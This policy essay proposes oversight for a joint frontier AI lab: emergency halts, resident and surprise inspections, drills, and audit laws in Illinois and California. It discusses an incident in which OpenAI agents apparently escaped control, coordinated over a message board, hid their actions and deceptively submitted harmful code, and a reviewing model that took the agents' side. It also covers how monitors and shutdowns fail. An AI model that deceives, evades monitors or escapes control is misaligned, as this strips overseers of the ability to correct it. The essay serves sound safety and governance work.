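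The treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council can block an inspection within 12 hours of the request. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so allies of the accused cannot stop it by stalling.

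No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may provoke a request in return. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Governments have preferred quieter methods, such as private questions, and they used separate fact-finding missions to investigate chemical attacks in Syria. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests is no better evidence of this than silence was in the case of Congress. After almost 30 years without a request, a first one would also be a bigger diplomatic step than it would have been in 1997.

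Five days is too long to wait before stopping a theft that may take only a few hours. The convention addresses a similar problem by requiring the host, within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. A joint lab could cut its outbound connections and preserve its logs while members argued about access.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can seek a special inspection when it concludes that the information from a country, including from routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. It does not have to prove a violation first or wait for a rival government to make an accusation.

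Special inspections are still rare. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to examine what its predecessor had done. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit two sites in North Korea after the agency's measurements did not match the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request alerted other governments, but the agency had no way to enter by force. The host of a joint lab could refuse inspectors in the same way, so the members need a way to stop the models without the host's permission.

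### Halting first and voting afterwards

Requiring every member of a joint lab to agree before a halt would make the lab very slow to stop. If ten governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing within a day, independently of one another, all ten would agree in time only 35% of the time. A better rule would let one person stop the work and have the governments decide when to restart it:

> If the safety officer or the deputy on duty reasonably suspects weight theft, loss of control or catastrophic misuse, they may halt any training, test or use of a model and cut the lab's outbound connections without consulting anyone first. The halt must not destroy data or interrupt a service on which people's safety depends. The officer must tell all members immediately and give them written reasons within 24 hours. Members must vote within 72 hours on whether to resume. Work resumes if two-thirds of those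 entitled to vote agree or, after 14 days, if a simple majority does. After 30 days the halt ends unless a majority votes to extend it. Neither a member suspected of causing the emergency nor a member that accused it may vote.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to restart the lab at first prevents a few impatient members from reopening it before investigators have learned anything. The later deadlines protect the lab from an officer or a minority of members who want to keep it closed. Excluding both accuser and accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, gives members less reason to accuse a rival just to remove its vote. A challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another, but here an official can act on a suspicion without naming any country, which should make the power easier to use.

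The time a lab loses to false alarms depends as much on the length of each halt as on the number of halts. Four false alarms a year would take up 12 days if each halt lasted three days, and about 44 if each lasted as long as OpenAI's pause in September. The members should therefore agree beforehand what evidence they need before they vote to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that rewards a model for success. In the documentation for a resumption vote, the lab should explain what caused the alarm, what it has changed, and how anyone would notice if the problem returned.

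The officer will need protection, because people will resent a false halt and give little credit for one that prevents a catastrophe. Members could appoint the officer for a single fixed term and prohibit dismissal for a halt ordered in good faith. They should also choose deputies from different countries, so that someone is always awake and no single government controls the post. On-call staff and automatic systems should still be able to stop work for an hour on their own, in case the officer does not answer.

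To stop the host from overriding a halt, the members could build the lab's computers to run a frontier model only while they receive regular permission from a system outside the host country. If the host cut the link to that system, the models would stop, much as OpenAI's research models do when Control Room fails. Anyone able to jam the link could also shut down the lab, but the members could restart a halted model once they had restored the connection. The host could still try to alter the computers to run without permission, so the other members would have to inspect them.

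## Where alarms are not enough: routine inspection and tests of the alarm

The host of a joint lab could alter the computers, or an engineer could forget to turn a monitor back on, without setting off an alarm. Nobody complains about such faults because they have not yet hurt anyone, so somebody has to look for them. Routine inspection costs more than waiting for reports, but it also shows how far an overseer can trust the reports it receives.

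### What inspection adds

Inspectors can find problems that suit everyone who knows about them, such as a reviewer's habit of approving models without reading the test results.

Safeguards can also fail silently, as in the American nuclear plants where equipment was out of order for at least 92 days. If a safeguard fails at random and only an inspection reveals it, the failure happens on average halfway between two inspections. So, when failures are rare,

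share of time out of order ≈ inspection interval / (2 × average time between failures)

A network monitor that fails once every 1,000 days would be out of order about 4.5% of the time if inspectors tested it every 90 days, and 0.35% of the time if they tested it weekly. Weekly visits would be expensive, but an inspectorate could automate a simple weekly test.

Inspectors can estimate how many faults the lab's own staff and monitors miss. Suppose staff and monitors report 12 faults in a year, and inspectors working separately find 10, including 6 that had already been reported. Staff and monitors therefore caught 60% of the faults the inspectors found. If they caught 60% of all faults, there were about 20, and nobody found 4 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for anyone to find, which is likely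 when a spy or an AI system is hiding them.

Inspection also produces a record of how agents behave in ordinary weeks. With a log of earlier tests, OpenAI's on-call staff could have checked on 27 June whether agents usually exchanged messages and moved around the network.

### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) examines when legislators who delegate power can still control how experts use it. Their companion paper on accountability sets out a model. An agency proposes to replace an existing policy, and the legislature does not know whether the proposal is better. An informed party says that it is better or worse, and may be lying. With probability v, a verifier reveals the truth, and a liar incurs a penalty t. The legislature can then spend resources to investigate for itself before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

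Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help the legislature learn from the informed party:

- lying carries a penalty
- someone with inside knowledge has visibly paid a price to act
- the informed party probably wants what the legislature wants
- someone may verify the message

Any of these conditions can help, and no single one is normally essential. But if none holds, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm. If investigating is also too expensive, the legislature effectively gives up the power it delegates.

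Inspectors can serve as the verifier. Suppose a manager would gain b by hiding a fault and the overseer would otherwise believe the lie. The manager will lie only if

(1 − v) · b > v · t

If b is $20 million and t is $50 million, lying pays only when inspectors check less than about 29% of such claims. Inspecting fewer than a third of the claims can therefore make all of them more reliable, provided the manager cannot predict which ones inspectors will choose.

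The second condition helps explain why a warning from an engineer who risks her job deserves more attention than an automated alert. Sentinels with opposing interests can help meet the fourth condition by checking each other's messages.

The model fits some AI risks poorly. In it, the informed party always sends a message, and the legislature always knows that there is a proposal to judge. If a thief copies an AI system's weights unnoticed, there is no informed party to send a message, and the overseer does not know there is anything to ask about. Penalties and rival sentinels cannot help in that case, so the overseer has to rely on inspection or on safeguards that work without an alarm. Inspection is also less reliable in practice than in the model's basic form, where an investigation always reveals the truth.

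### Inspectors see what the lab shows them

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much an investigation depends on the terms of access. OpenAI first planned for Wijk and two colleagues to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The team and the company agreed on seven questions, which covered topics such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The team could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. Most of what outsiders know about why staff missed the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

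The team could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's submission of harmful code was malicious and deceptive. The team did not notice Sol lying but could not rule that out.

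METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. At that rate, an inspectorate working 250 days a year would use about $17 million of computing annually. The inspectorate should have its own computing budget and use models from a developer it is not inspecting.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The team's private report included more than 100 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

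In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI described the work as a third-party assessment that would lead to an independent report. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders but objected that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the report was not independent in any sense because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the team's first data proved insufficient.

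The critics are right about the scope, but their case against the findings is weaker. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigations in future, and that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A permanent inspectorate with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

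The team first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On its last return visit, the team received a much fuller set, and Ryan Greenblatt, its member from Redwood, said that its understanding of events then "shifted greatly". If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the team's account could have been seriously wrong even if no one had lied.

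The investigators also checked whether they had been given enough transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors elsewhere can do the same by taking a record from one system, such as a network log, and asking for the matching record from another.

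METR had called for broader access before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Common Dreams reports that two writers from the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. A legal right of entry would not by itself allow investigators to publish everything they found, and disputes like the one over redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic would probably recur.

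Finding qualified inspectors is difficult too, because the labs want to hire the same people. Ziosi and others' Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law lists 18 writers and advisers, one of whom had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI by the time it appeared. Such moves are not improper, but an inspector who hopes to work for a lab may hesitate to anger it. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Good pay and a waiting period before inspectors can join a lab would help, though a long wait would put off some applicants.

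### Who pays for inspection at a joint lab

A joint lab's members may spend too little on inspection even if they all want the same thing. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) models two legislative committees overseeing one agency. Either committee can pay for an audit, but both learn the result, so each prefers that the other pay.

If an inspection costs $20 million and ten governments would each gain $3 million from it, their combined gain of $30 million exceeds the cost, but none would pay for it alone. This problem does not arise if the inspection costs less than $3 million, because any one government would then pay for it, or if it costs more than $30 million, because the cost would then exceed their combined gain.

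Better inspection methods can sometimes make governments less likely to learn the truth about a lab. Suppose that knowing the truth is worth $100 million to each of two governments, and that an inspection costs $20 million and has a 70% chance of revealing it. If one government inspects, a second, independent inspection raises the chance of learning the truth from 70% to 91%. That increase is worth $21 million to the government paying for it, so both inspect. If better methods raise each inspection's chance of success to 75%, a second inspection adds only 18.75 percentage points. That is worth $18.75 million to each government, less than the inspection costs, so only one inspects and the chance of learning the truth falls from 91% to 75%.

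Gailmard's committees share everything they learn, but members of a joint lab might keep their findings secret. Secrecy would make them less tempted to rely on each other, but they would repeat each other's work and might miss problems that only show up when findings are combined. Gailmard also allows for private benefits, such as publicity for the committee that investigates. A government might benefit privately by collecting technical secrets during inspections, which would encourage it to inspect more but not to look for the right things.

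A shared inspectorate with a single budget largely solves the problem, because it can weigh the cost of an inspection against the benefit to all members. But a member government that dislikes its findings may try to cut its budget, so the founding agreement should fix each member's contribution for several years at a time. Members could still pay late. The United Nations and the IAEA can suspend the vote of a country that owes two years' contributions, but that is a long time to leave a frontier lab without inspectors. A joint lab could collect a year's money in advance and suspend a member's vote once its payment is three months late.

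Visiting inspectors see a lab only on the days they come, a weakness that resident inspectors address. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site, with free access to the plant and its records. They learn how the plant normally runs and can reach the control room soon after something goes wrong. But living near a plant can make inspectors too friendly with its staff, so the NRC limits the length of each posting.

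Residents can also miss serious problems. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating into the lid of its reactor vessel, but it was workers repairing a nozzle who found the cavity in 2002. A joint lab should combine residents, who know the place, with visiting teams of specialists, who have no personal ties to the staff. The residents should come from several countries and report to the inspectorate, not to their own governments. Because they visit every part of the lab routinely, their presence does not imply that anyone is suspected of wrongdoing, as a challenge inspection would.

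### Testing the alarm

An overseer can measure how well an alarm system works by giving it something to detect. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Such tests may also keep people alert when real cases are rare, and someone watching for theft of an AI model's weights may never see one. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in simulated images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

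At an AI lab, inspectors could try to send out a large file of random numbers that looks like a model's weights. They could pose as a user planning an attack, or have an agent break its rules in a sealed environment. They could also ask an employee to send a fictional warning through the confidential reporting line. Some tests should look innocent at first, as the alert of 27 June did.

Unannounced drills test the whole response. An observer records when the warning sign appeared and when staff noticed it, confirmed it, reported it, decided what to do and stopped the work. Each step is timed separately because a fast total can hide a slow step. In September, OpenAI's monitors raised the alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed. A drill that actually stopped a job might have exposed that fault beforehand. Most drills can stop a small, cheap job, but the lab should occasionally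 stop a large one, because the shutdown may work differently at that scale.

Staff may start to assume that every alarm is a drill, just as an AI model may suspect that it is being tested. Staff should therefore have to carry out the full response before anyone tells them whether the event was real.

Passing a few drills proves little. A lab would have to pass 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than one in ten, and even then the result would apply only to dangers like those in the drills.

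Auditors should also reopen alarms that staff closed without action. A random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake if staff wrongly closed 5% of these alarms, but only about a 6% chance if they wrongly closed one in 1,000. Auditors should therefore read all the most serious closed alarms as well as a random sample, and look for connections between them, which nobody did in time with OpenAI's three early warnings.

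The pass marks below are illustrative, and an overseer would need to adjust them after a few months of results.

| Test | How often | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a dummy set of weights | Monthly | The lab cuts the connection before 1% of the file has left |
| An agent breaking rules in a sealed environment | Monthly | An alert within 15 minutes and a halt within five more, even with the automatic shutdown disabled |
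| Inspectors posing as dangerous users | 20 conversations a month | A trained reviewer sees at least 18 within a day |
| A warning through the confidential line | Twice a year | The safety officer receives it within an hour |
| An unannounced drill at night or a weekend | Every three months | Less than an hour from first sign to halt, and all members informed within another hour |
| Audit of closed alarms | Monthly | Auditors find no serious alarm that staff closed without a written reason |

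The inspectorate should keep the raw results and choose the test dates, since a lab that chose the dates could prepare for each test. The inspectorate should treat a failure as a near miss and set a deadline for the repair. Punishing the staff on duty would give them a reason to hide the next failure.

### Laws on outside checks

METR has shown that labs will accept some checks without an incident to prompt them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies decided how much of that evidence METR could publish, and each could decline to take part next time.

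Illinois has gone further. On 6 July 2026, its governor signed the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to assess its internal controls as well as its compliance. The law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and bars developers from tying the auditor's pay to the result.

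The developer still chooses the auditor, and can require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking. These restrictions reasonably protect against theft, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The audit covers compliance with a safety framework that the developer writes, so a developer could pass by following a weak one.

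California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, concerns who is fit to do such work. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures for suspending those that fall short, including for poor cybersecurity. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

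SB 813 does not require any developer to use one of these verifiers. The main incentive to use one is that a court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case. The verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at a particular lab. California will therefore approve inspectors before it requires any inspections, which makes sense only if a duty to inspect follows.

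A yearly audit can find a missing policy or a monitor that has never worked, but it will miss a safeguard that fails in March and starts working again in May. Neither state's audit rules provide for unannounced visits. A joint lab's founding agreement would have to add resident inspectors, surprise tests and access to unredacted evidence.

### Dividing the work

Inspection also takes time, so it cannot stop a theft that lasts six hours or a group of agents that spreads overnight. For the fastest harms, the lab needs safeguards that are already in operation when the harm starts, and inspectors have to confirm that they work. The table divides the work on that basis.

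| Risk | What alarms can carry | What inspection must carry | What needs prevention by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Reports of odd access requests, and warnings to likely victims after a theft | Finding stray copies, testing the limits on outbound data, and comparing access logs with approved work | Hardware limits on outbound data, few copies, and encryption keys that no member holds alone |
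| Loss of control | Reports of agents breaking rules, and quick halts while the system is still containable | Reading training records and closed alarms together, and testing monitors and shutdowns | Sealed test environments, records that agents cannot alter, and computers that stop when the control system fails |
| Catastrophic misuse | Reports of threatening users and suspicious orders, and early detection of outbreaks | Sampling conversations that filters passed, reviewing closed cases, and posing as dangerous users | Tests before release, withholding the weights of dangerous models, and screening of DNA orders before suppliers fill them |
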